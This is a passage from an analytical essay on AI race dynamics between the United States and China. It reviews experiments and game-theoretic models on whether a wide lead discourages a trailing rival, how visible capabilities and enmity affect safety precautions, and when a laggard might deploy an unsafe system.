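| Short races, played first | 1.67 | 1.47 | 0.97 | 59% |
| Long races, played second | 1.68 | 1.36 | 0.59 | 35% |

Players who were behind cut their effort by a third to two-thirds compared with players who were level. Some of their remaining effort fits the theory, in which a player only one point behind should sometimes sprint. The averages may exaggerate discouragement a little, since a player who skips a round is more likely to be behind in the next. But every player started some races ahead and others behind by the same number of points, so the difference can't be due only to some players being keener than others.

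Followers became less persistent with experience. Whichever type of race came first, they bought fewer points in the second half of the session, presumably because they had learned that chasing a leader was rarely worthwhile. A government will not get to repeat the AGI race, so the first-half figures of 59 and 68 percent are probably the better comparison for a state, although its officials would also think for longer than a student with a minute to decide.

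Kassab and Xie's results also count against the idea that small and large deficits have opposite effects. In one of their regressions, being behind at all reduced purchases by 1.15 points per round, or by about 0.5 if both players had bought points in the previous round. Each further point of deficit reduced purchases by only about 0.02. The drop came mostly from falling behind at all, and players who were slightly behind did not try harder. The regression fits a single slope to leaders and followers, so it could miss a sharper fall at large deficits.

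The same regression suggests that learning from a rival keeps followers in the race. They bought about one point more after a round in which they had received the extra point than after a round in which they had not. But they could receive it only by buying something themselves, so part of the difference comes from people who were already trying and kept trying. The result still fits the theoretical prediction that published research helps keep a laggard in the race.

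An earlier experiment, Zizzo (2002), found less discouragement when it tested the Harris and Vickers model of a race with luck. Contrary to the model's prediction, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. The model also predicts that a widening gap leaves the leader racing alone, which did not happen. Luck may explain why Zizzo's followers gave up less than Kassab and Xie's. AI research surely resembles Zizzo's game more than a race in which every unit of money buys a known amount of progress.

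If the competition has no finish line, a 2010 experiment by Breitmoser and co-authors is more relevant. According to Kassab and Xie, participants in these endless races responded less to the conditions of the race than theory predicts. A model in which people make mistakes, but make serious ones less often, described them better than one in which they calculate perfectly. A laggard that behaved this way would cut its effort gradually as the gap grew, instead of dropping out once the gap reached a certain size.

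Silipo (2005) bears on the deal that advocates of a wide lead want to offer China. Its players could research jointly or alone. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started unequal, and partners tended to separate as they approached the finish. This is a reason to doubt that a gap makes cooperation easier, especially late in a race. It doesn't rule out Aschenbrenner's bargain, because Silipo's players could not offer a share of the prize to a rival who stopped.

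### Effort above the theoretical level

Sheremeta (2013) reports that people in contest experiments usually spend significantly more than the equilibrium amount, both in raffle-like contests and in all-pay auctions, where the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their bid. The exception is the rank-order tournament, where the best performer wins, performance depends on effort and luck, and average effort is close to the equilibrium prediction.

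In a short review of the experiments, Sheremeta concludes that people spend more than the theory predicts, but that the laboratory evidence still supports most of the theory's predictions about changes in effort, including the discouragement effect. Klein Teeselink and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the 2015 survey of contest experiments by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta.

This affects how an analyst should read Chinese budgets. In the raffle, theory predicts that the laggard's effort falls from 0.25 to 0.22 when the frontrunner's cost halves. If real competitors spend 50% more than predicted, the laggard's effort would fall from 0.375 to 0.33. An analyst who compared 0.33 with the theoretical 0.25 would conclude that the lead had made the laggard race harder, when it had reduced the laggard's effort by a ninth.

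Because people in these experiments overspend, a laggard can be discouraged and still spend more than a rational competitor would in an equal race. Governments have another reason to overspend, because the officials who choose the budget do not pay for it, while the participants lose their own earnings.

### Firms behind the leader

Studies of companies cover real research over many years, but two of the best known seem to disagree. Lerner (1997) found that disk-drive makers that trailed the industry's leader innovated more. Aghion and co-authors (2005) found that companies far behind the technological frontier innovate less as competition increases.

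Lerner's finding, which concerns a firm's position in the race, suggests that trailing does not stop a company from innovating. But innovation is a result, so it does not directly measure effort. A trailing company can adopt techniques that the leader has already proved, so it may release more improvements for the same money. Companies that give up altogether can also disappear from an industry, which leaves researchers counting the more determined laggards. This second problem matters less for China, which will still exist if its AGI programme fails.

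Aghion and co-authors studied how a change in competition affects firms at a given distance from the frontier, so their finding does not directly show the effect of a wider gap. Fiercer competition cuts the profit a laggard can expect after catching up, because the laggard will then have to compete on price with an equal rival. Aghion and other co-authors reproduced the pattern in a 2018 laboratory experiment, which Kassab and Xie describe. When competition increased, firms that were level with their rivals invested more in research and laggards invested less.

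This mechanism probably applies only weakly between states. A company that catches up with a strong rival can end up with thin margins, but if Beijing caught up with Washington, neither could dominate the other, which may be most of what Beijing wants. More hostility between the two countries would make parity more valuable to the laggard, whereas more competition between firms makes it less valuable. Individual Chinese AI companies are more like the firms in these studies, and one that fell far behind might well stop competing at the frontier and sell cheaper or more specialised models.

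### Small and large deficits

The evidence that a small deficit motivates people is weak. That claim is half of the popular account of this research, and the other half is that a large deficit makes people give up. The support for the claim about small deficits comes from one period of NBA games, the other leagues Pipke studied and a task in which effort was free. In the pooled match data the effect is close to zero, and when effort cost money in Kassab and Xie's study, players who were behind did less than players who were level.

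The claim about large deficits has better support, although much of it comes from the laboratory. Berger and Pope cite experiments by Müller and Schotter in which low-ability participants dropped out or made almost no effort after learning how their ability compared with others'. Babington and colleagues cite a finding by Boudreau and co-authors that the presence of star programmers has a similar effect on less skilled ones. Outside the laboratory, Klein Teeselink and colleagues cite studies of tennis and political campaigns in which falling well behind led to further losses. Tennis is a better comparison for two states than golf, because each match has only two players and second place is worth nothing. But a player who loses two sets in a row may have been weaker all along, so these studies need more careful controls than an experiment does.

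Most of this behaviour falls short of giving up. Followers in Kassab and Xie's study kept buying points in races they had almost no chance of winning, and those in Zizzo's invested nearly as much as the leaders unless they were far behind. If nothing else changed, a reasonable starting estimate is that a clear and lasting deficit would cut a laggard's effort by about a third, though the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

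A wider American lead would also change what China stands to lose. Participants in these experiments had nothing to fear from the winner, and those who quit lost only what they had already spent. In the raffle model, effort rises in proportion to the difference in value between winning and losing. If an inexperienced follower makes 59 to 68 percent of the effort it would make in a level race, that difference has to grow by about 50 to 70 percent to bring its effort back to that level. An American lead large enough to threaten China's security could plausibly raise the stakes by that much.

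## How a wider lead can make the race safer, and why visibility matters

The case for a wide lead is stronger on safety than on effort. A frontrunner that is far ahead can take precautions without losing the race, even if the laggard never gives up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models this idea. But in the model, teams can also become more reckless when they know how far each team has got.

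### What a lead buys

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. As in the earlier example of careful and fast competitors, a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0.

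Suppose that two teams know each other's capability. Let Δ now stand for the frontrunner's lead in capability, not for a change in the chance of winning as it did earlier. If the frontrunner chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)·*s*. The laggard has no reason to undercut the frontrunner if

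*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)·*s*, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The frontrunner wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

| Enmity | Lead | Frontrunner's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |

In the model, a wider lead makes the race safer because the frontrunner chooses to take more precautions. When enmity is 1, the laggard takes none, however far behind it is, but this does no harm because only the winner builds anything. The model therefore supports the slow-down claim much more than the discouragement claim. Because the model has no budgets, a laggard can only decide whether winning is worth the extra danger. It cannot spend more or leave the race.

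Enmity matters as much as the lead. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.6 while enmity rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the frontrunner's safety stays at 0.67. An American project that tripled its lead but also made defeat three times as bad for China would be no safer than before.

### From months to safety

In this model, a lead of 0.2 gives a team the same advantage as skipping a fifth of all possible precautions. To convert a lead in months to this scale, an analyst has to know how long complete safety would delay a project. If the delay is five years, a nine-month lead equals 0.15, which at enmity 0.9 produces a safety level of only 0.17. Even a 24-month lead produces only 0.44. If the delay is one year, nine months produces 0.83, and 24 months is more than enough for complete safety. If Lifland is right that very low risk would take many years of slowdown, no lead now under discussion would produce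 much safety by itself.

The lead that matters is the one over the nearest rival, which for an American company is usually another American company. If Anthropic is a few weeks behind, OpenAI cannot use up a nine-month lead over China without risking being overtaken by Anthropic. A national AGI project that merged the American companies would remove this problem. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams in most situations. In their model, if enmity is 0.9, all capabilities are public and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3, going from five teams to two lowers the average chance of disaster from 51 percent to 27 percent. The benefit is smaller if American companies mind losing to each other much less than they mind losing to China, because China may then already be the rival that limits how careful they can be.

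### Adding luck

In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck by letting the lower score win some of the time. If the two scores are k1 and k2, side 1 wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m·(k1 − k2))),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, on a different scale from the exponent *d* used earlier for the raffle. A side whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 percent when it is 6 and 98 percent when it is 20.

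Luck has two opposite effects on safety. The laggard, which is usually the less careful side, wins more often. But both sides also gain less by cutting corners, so they cut fewer. Solving the equations for two sides that know each other's capability, with enmity at 0.9, gives these chances of disaster:

| Lead | *m* = 2 (much luck) | *m* = 6 | No luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 63% | 100% |
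| 0.2 | 2% | 60% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 40% | 33% |

A wide lead makes the race safer in the two right-hand columns, though less so when luck plays some part. In the left-hand column, it makes the race slightly more dangerous, because a laggard that will probably lose anyway risks little by cutting corners and sometimes wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and co-authors in which a larger gap raises the risk whenever enmity is high.

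Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the research matures, and they give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. The US government increased funding until the project cost 0.4 percent of national income, and it went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had entered the war by then, so higher stakes could also explain the change.

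If AI follows the same path, the last stage before AGI will be the most decisive, so the benefit of a wide lead and the harm of a narrow one would both be greatest then.

### When rivals cannot see the lead

So far both sides have known the size of the gap. Suppose instead that each side knows only its own capability, and that capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.44. If luck plays no part and enmity is 0.9, each side chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1.9. A frontrunner with a capability of 1.4 chooses 0.74, however capable its rival is.

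Now both sides publish their capabilities. If the rival has a capability of 1.2, the gap is 0.2 and the frontrunner has to cut its safety to 0.22. If the rival has 0.2, the frontrunner can raise its safety to 1. Publication therefore makes the race safer when the gap is wide but more dangerous when it is narrow. For this frontrunner, it improves safety only if the lead is more than 0.66.

Armstrong and colleagues average over all the gaps that might occur. They also consider teams that do not even know their own capability. They compare these teams to AI researchers who know their resources but not how hard the problem is. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

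| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.9, from 0 to 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.9, from 0 to 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Complete ignorance is safest, because a team that may well already be ahead has little reason to cut corners. When capability varies widely, secrecy is safer than openness, because a reckless team can win under secrecy only if both teams are weak, while under openness it can win if the two are close, which is more likely.

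Luck can change whether secrecy or openness is safer. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, which is the middle row of the table with luck added, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The difference cannot be large everywhere above 6, because the two risks in the table are equal again, at 49 percent, once luck disappears. They advise sharing information early in a race, when progress is uncertain, and keeping it private near the end.

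These averages would help someone writing disclosure rules before anyone knew who was ahead. A forecaster judging a national AGI project already has a rough idea of the gap, so the example of the single frontrunner is more useful. With the gap at its current size, proof of exactly where each side stands would probably make both less careful. After several years of a successful American project, the same proof might make them more careful.

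### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four episodes, sorted by the size of the gap and by whether rivals could see it.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden capabilities | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Public capabilities | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

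Of the four races, the missile race comes closest to the discouragement claim, because the Soviet Union tried to discourage the United States with a lead it did not have. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959. But the Americans hurried to catch up, and by 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Americans might have held back if Khrushchev could have proved his boast.

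Fear of being behind can explain the American build-up only until 1961, when Washington learned that it was well ahead. The United States then went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965. Also, missile counts measure effort, while the model keeps budgets fixed and predicts only how much safety each side gives up.

The Soviet Union did prove its strength in space by launching Sputnik, the first satellite, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. President Eisenhower then reversed his decision to give the speed of the American satellite programme a low priority. An American attempt failed in December, and another succeeded in January 1958. Emery-Xu and colleagues class this as a small gap because the United States followed within four months. In October, though, American officials could not be sure that they would catch up so quickly, and their burst of effort helped keep the gap short.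 An analyst who judged the gap by what Americans could see that month might call it large. Sputnik would then count against the model, which predicts that a visible large gap calms the race.

South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were, so they did not respond. This shows that secrecy can prevent a race from starting. The case is weak evidence about small gaps, because South Africa was far behind both superpowers, and the neighbours it had overtaken were not competing with it.

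The last case is the treaty under which most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that countries such as Argentina and Brazil stayed out of a race because everyone could see how far behind they were. But members of the treaty also received civilian nuclear technology, and a country that tried to build a bomb risked severe international retaliation. The treaty therefore looks more like Aschenbrenner's bargain than a case where a visible gap alone discouraged laggards. It suggests that a lead can support such a deal if the frontrunner offers something useful and can detect cheating.

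North Korea built a bomb anyway, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to high enmity. But they also describe fairly high enmity between South Africa and the superpowers, and they class that case as low-risk. Without a separate measure of enmity, the model can fit almost any outcome. The four episodes show how the mechanisms might work, but they don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues already had it when they chose and classified them.

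The Manhattan Project supports one part of the theory and challenges another. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one, which supports the idea that even a frontrunner stays afraid when its lead is hidden. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who wrote that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was obvious. In the Armstrong model, a frontrunner with a safe lead is always careful, but the builders of the atomic bomb were not. A national AGI project might also take unnecessary risks unless someone had the authority to slow it down.

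### What China can see of the American lead

Test score comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. A Chinese planner who read this would learn that the American lead was larger than it looked, but not how much larger. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could also be narrower than the visible one.

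An independent evaluator can make part of the hidden gap visible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examine their most capable internal models. According to an online summary, METR found that none was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented as of 19 May. The hidden part of the lead was therefore at most a few months in early 2026, and the November reports suggest it has grown since.

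Washington could use such an evaluator to show its lead without revealing its methods, but Beijing would have reasons to doubt the findings. According to the same summary, companies could have specific claims removed and could leave the exercise without public notice. Khrushchev's boast failed for lack of proof, and China might not accept an American organisation's report on American companies as proof.

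Companies also reveal progress when they warn about danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish such a warning and a rival that can respond by speeding up. The warning makes rushing look more dangerous, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made a lot of progress. A rival that thinks it can still catch up may therefore speed up. In the model, this effect reverses when the lead is insurmountable, because news of progress then discourages the rival.

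Suppose that 70 percent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are well advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory issuing a warning is at least 50 percent likely to be one of them. Suppose a warning is worth 3 to the laboratory before the expense of preparing the report, and that a faster rival reduces this value by 4 for an advanced laboratory and by 2 for a less advanced one. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 55 percent of warnings, and advanced laboratories publish their findings less than half as often as the others, so published warnings understate how far ahead the leading laboratories are.

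Ding has little direct evidence that news of progress makes rivals hurry. In one example, OpenAI says it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Starting a mathematics project is much easier than starting a national AI programme, but the episode shows how quickly a company can react to a rumour.

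Hidden progress matters most if the two sides try to slow down together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two developers that choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster grows as the best AI moves further beyond what safety research can handle. In one equilibrium, the frontrunner pauses or slows to the pace of safety research while the laggard keeps racing until it catches up, and then both go slowly. The laggard never gives up, and the race becomes safer because the frontrunner lets it catch up.

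The frontrunner slows down to let the laggard catch up only if it expects the laggard to slow down afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, the laggard will race whatever happens. Slowing down until the laggard draws level is then worth 0.3396 to the frontrunner, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. That small difference is enough to keep the frontrunner racing instead of using its lead for safety.

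Fudenberg and Koh then let each side hide its newest models for a fixed time. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development and models stay hidden for six months, a developer that secretly races gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. When the risk is low, an agreement to go slowly fails even if the hidden period is short. At moderate risk it lasts only if the period is short enough, and at high risk it can last even if the period is long. A national AGI project that kept its best models secret would therefore make a joint slowdown with China harder.

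Better monitoring does not always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers developers that cannot restart after stopping and suspect their rival may never stop. Very slow detection can keep both racing until disaster. But at moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can also prevent an early stop, because each side prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. Both are willing to stop without waiting only if detection is faster still.

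### Ambiguity or speed

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about whether uncertainty or haste is the main danger. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's progress and intentions. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's programme is defensive will assume the worst and expand its own. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be worse, because software and data are harder to count than missiles.

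Kreps therefore argues that faster development could be safer, because it would shorten the ambiguous period. She also expects AGI to help governments foresee how a crisis might escalate. Her argument depends on moderate transparency, where rivals can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She admits that states may not provide it, because a state that opens up while its rival stays secret could lose an advantage. She also concedes that China might prefer secrecy.

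Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the pace of competition is the danger. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Companies had sometimes held new models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test them. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain some of this change. His evidence comes from companies that are close to one another in the race and can see each other's products, which is where the Armstrong model predicts the most corner-cutting. It does not show how a laggard two years behind would behave.

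Part of the disagreement is about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Hurrying could prevent many crises if it shortens decades of uncertainty, but if only a year or two remains, it removes little uncertainty and leaves less time for safety work that has barely begun. AI progress since 2025 has been much closer to Brundage's timetable, which weakens the case for hurrying but not for transparency.

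A national AGI project like the one Aschenbrenner describes would move as fast as Kreps wants, but it would lack the transparency she assumes. Brundage wants rivals to agree on basic safety and security standards and let inspectors check compliance, partly by tracking advanced chips. He acknowledges that counting chips would not show who controls them, what they are being used for or how good each side's algorithms are. Chinese inspectors might learn that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China and still not know whether its best model was three months or three years ahead.

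## When a trailing rival deploys an unsafe system anyway

In the Armstrong model, a laggard that takes no precautions does no harm, because only the winner builds anything. A real laggard could deploy a dangerous system while still behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which either side can do this at any time. A gap can then make the race safer or much more dangerous, depending on how much the laggard fears defeat and how well its weaker technology works.

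### Three levels of knowledge

Two states race to gain a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's. In every period, each state either waits or deploys, which means building a version of the technology and trying to win with it. An attempt can succeed, cause a disaster that harms both states, or change nothing.

A state at level 1 can build only one version of the technology, which it understands poorly. A state at level 2 can choose between the most powerful version it can build, which it understands equally poorly, and a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to bring victory but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. If a period ends without a victory or a disaster, each state has a fixed chance of moving up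 a level. Waiting can therefore bring a state closer to safe technology, but it also gives its rival more time to win.

The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. These are the earlier payoffs minus 1, so *e* is still the enmity. Stafford and colleagues assume that *e* is below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

The paper compares a race in which one state is at technology level 2 and the other at level 1 with a race in which both are at level 2. Its main result (Proposition 2) depends on enmity multiplied by "low-tech performance", which is the chance that an attempt with level-1 technology ends the race, in either victory or disaster. If the risk of disaster is fixed, low-tech performance rises only when the laggard's chance of winning rises.

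When the product is very small, nobody deploys until the technology is safe. In a middle range, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Above a threshold, the laggard deploys immediately, and catching up makes the race safer because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The proof requires the cautious version to be nearly safe, the powerful version to be moderately risky, and progress to be either slow enough or fast enough. The same pattern appeared in numerical checks under a wider range of conditions.

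Solving the game with values from the paper shows how large the effect can be. An attempt with the most powerful version available below level 3 causes a disaster 11 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the cautious version. Each state has a 1 percent chance per period of moving up a level. The last two columns give the chance that the race ends in disaster.

| Enmity | Laggard's chance of winning per attempt | Laggard's choice | Disaster risk, starting with a gap | Disaster risk, starting level |
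| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 3% | Wait | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 3% | Wait | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 3% | Deploy | 41% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 1% | Wait | 8% | 8% |

At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard deploys even though each attempt is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. Its attempts account for more than nine-tenths of the disaster risk, since the frontrunner uses the cautious version. If the laggard's chance of winning falls from 3 percent to 1 percent, it stops deploying and the risk drops to 8 percent. So a capable but frustrated laggard is far more dangerous than a hopeless one. With these values, a gap can raise the risk by 34 percentage points but never lowers it by more than about 4.

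### When the gamble pays

A simplified version with a single decision, which is not in the paper, makes the laggard's reasoning easier to follow. If the laggard deploys now, it wins with probability *w* and causes a disaster with probability *d*. If it waits, it wins safely with probability *p*. In every other case, the frontrunner wins safely. Deploying is worth −*d* − *e*(1 − *w* − *d*) to the laggard and waiting is worth −*e*(1 − *p*), so the gamble pays if

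*e* > *d* / (*w* + *d* − *p*).

| Case | *w* | *d* | *p* | Enmity above which the laggard gambles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting position | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Wider lead closes only the patient route | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Wider lead also ruins the gamble | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

A wider lead can therefore make the laggard either more or less likely to gamble on an unsafe system. At an enmity of 0.35, a laggard that would have waited will gamble if the wider lead removes only its chance of winning by waiting. At an enmity of 0.5, a laggard that would have gambled will wait if the wider lead also makes the gamble much less likely to succeed. But if the wider lead also makes the laggard fear defeat more, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the laggard will still gamble.

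This rule approximates the full game well when progress is slow. With *p* at zero and the 3 percent and 11 percent chances used above, both give a threshold of 0.79.

How the United States widened its lead could affect which of these cases applied. A faster American project would reduce China's chance of overtaking by patient work, but it would not make Chinese models weaker. It would lower *w* only if American systems could block or outperform a reckless Chinese deployment. Export controls on chips would look more hostile, but they would probably reduce both *p* and *w*, because they would slow Chinese research and limit how many copies of a finished system China could run.

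The laggard also has to consider how dangerous the frontrunner's system is. Suppose it causes a disaster with probability *r* whenever the frontrunner deploys it. Then *r* + (1 − *r*)*e* replaces *e* in the rule. If *r* is 20 percent, the starting threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.25. A laggard that thinks the frontrunner is reckless has less reason to hold back, so a frontrunner that visibly used its lead for safety work would make deploying an unsafe system less attractive to the laggard.

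### Why the Armstrong model gives a different answer

In the Armstrong model, a big enough lead guarantees victory, whereas Stafford and colleagues let a laggard deploy and win from behind. Their assumption fits AI better if a system can give its owner a decisive advantage without being the best in the world. For example, a frontrunner might develop a model that could automate most AI research but delay using it until it was safe. A laggard nine months behind would reach the same level nine months later. If the frontrunner was still waiting, the laggard could use its own model immediately and gain the decisive advantage first.

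The Armstrong model fits better if the frontrunner's defences would defeat anything the laggard deployed. A frontrunner that had paused all its work, including on defences, would be less likely to have such defences.

Stafford and colleagues hold the speed of progress constant and ignore the cost of research, so a laggard in their model can neither spend more nor save money by leaving the race. They expect that in a race where a laggard could give up, effort and corner-cutting would be highest just before it did. If so, a national AGI project would cause the most danger while its lead was growing from large to too large to close. They also suggest that a state in an expensive race could deploy early just to stop paying for it, though they think this would be rare.

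Some of their other simplifications matter less, because the pattern survived when they repeated the analysis for disasters that harm only the state responsible, for more than two states, and for technology that never becomes perfectly safe. When the technology never becomes perfectly safe, a gap of two levels is the most dangerous position if enmity and low-tech performance are both high, and the safest if either is low. They also always choose the equilibrium with the least risk of disaster, so their estimates are best cases. The value of *w* for China is a bigger unknown. Nobody has measured how likely a Chinese model of a given quality would be to give China a decisive advantage, and Chinese leaders might overestimate that likelihood.

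### Safety research can encourage a gamble

An American lead is supposed to give researchers more time to work on safety, and their results might reach China through publication or theft. Stafford and colleagues find that the spread of these results can increase the danger through what they call risk compensation. Making a powerful system somewhat safer reduces the risk of each deployment, but it may also persuade states to deploy a system they otherwise wouldn't have.

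In one example, enmity is only 0.3. If the most powerful version causes a disaster in 25 percent of attempts, both sides wait while there is a gap and use the cautious version if the laggard catches up. The race then ends in disaster about 4 percent of the time. If safety research cuts that 25 percent rate to 15 percent, both sides deploy their most powerful versions at once, and the race's chance of ending in disaster rises to 16 percent. Further safety improvements reduce that chance.

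Sharing safety methods can make a rival more willing to deploy, but this effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who may already be willing to deploy their most powerful systems. If China would deploy unsafe systems anyway, sharing American safety methods would make that less dangerous. But if China is holding back because its systems are unsafe, sharing a partial fix could do more harm than sharing nothing, because China might then deploy them.

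### When the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a different choice, in which each state either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, while a winner that paused has no such risk. Pausing lowers a state's capability by 0.15, but the state can still win. A safe victory is worth 1, and a loss of control subtracts *C* from everyone's payoff, where *C* can be larger than anything at stake in the contest between the states.

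The model has four possible outcomes: both states race ("Preemption"), both pause ("Safe Harmony"), each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause ("Trust"), or the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races ("Subversion"). The table applies the model's formulas to bitter enemies, for whom a safe defeat is worth 0, when there is little uncertainty about the technology. The second column converts *C* to the enmity scale used earlier.

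| Cost of losing control | Enmity | States level | Lead of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | 0.33 | Both pause if they trust each other | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | 0.17 | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause |

A lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway and gains little from racing. It makes the laggard less willing, because the laggard will probably lose if it pauses and so has little to protect. When the harm from losing control is 2, a lead of 0.2 rules out the joint pause that two evenly matched states could have reached. When the harm is 5, the states don't need to trust each other at the same lead, because the frontrunner pauses regardless and the laggard is too afraid of a disaster to exploit the pause.

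Subversion is still safer than an open race. With a lead of 0.2, the racing laggard wins 38 percent of the time, so the chance of disaster is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent when both race. With a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to about 1 percent. The laggard keeps racing at that distance partly because racing has no downside for it in this model. Its racing is also less dangerous than in Stafford and colleagues' example because it rarely gets to deploy a system.

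A credible offer to the loser could change the laggard's choice. When the harm from losing control is 2 and the lead is 0.2, the laggard pauses too if it values a safe defeat at 0.35 instead of 0. This supports combining a lead with an offer, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei propose.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. Much of their evidence is open letters, American opinion polls and new safety institutes, mostly in Western countries, and it reveals little about how Chinese leaders see the danger. Their model also has only one round, which ends when one state succeeds, though they acknowledge that a losing state might continue its own project.

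### When a bigger disaster deters nobody

Roussel and colleagues find that a severe enough disaster makes states pause. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. If a state expects the same chance of the same disaster whether it or its rival deploys first, the disaster doesn't affect its choice, and it deploys to gain the advantage of being first. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which states deploy even though they expect a net loss. This region grows as the disaster gets worse, because the expected losses grow while the incentive to deploy stays the same.

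The disagreement comes from different assumptions about the rival. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy if the other side waits. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when one state pauses, its rival may also have paused, and then no disaster happens. Tan's argument also weakens if the laggard's system is more dangerous than the frontrunner's, as in Stafford and colleagues' example, because the laggard then adds to the danger by going first. A Chinese government would be close to Tan's case if it thought American AI was at least as likely to go wrong as its own, and further from it if it had evidence that the American system was safe.

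Tan proposes sharing the winner's prize and making developers liable for unsafe deployment. No court could enforce liability between the United States and China during a race, so only the shared prize looks practical between states.

### A laggard that carries on after losing

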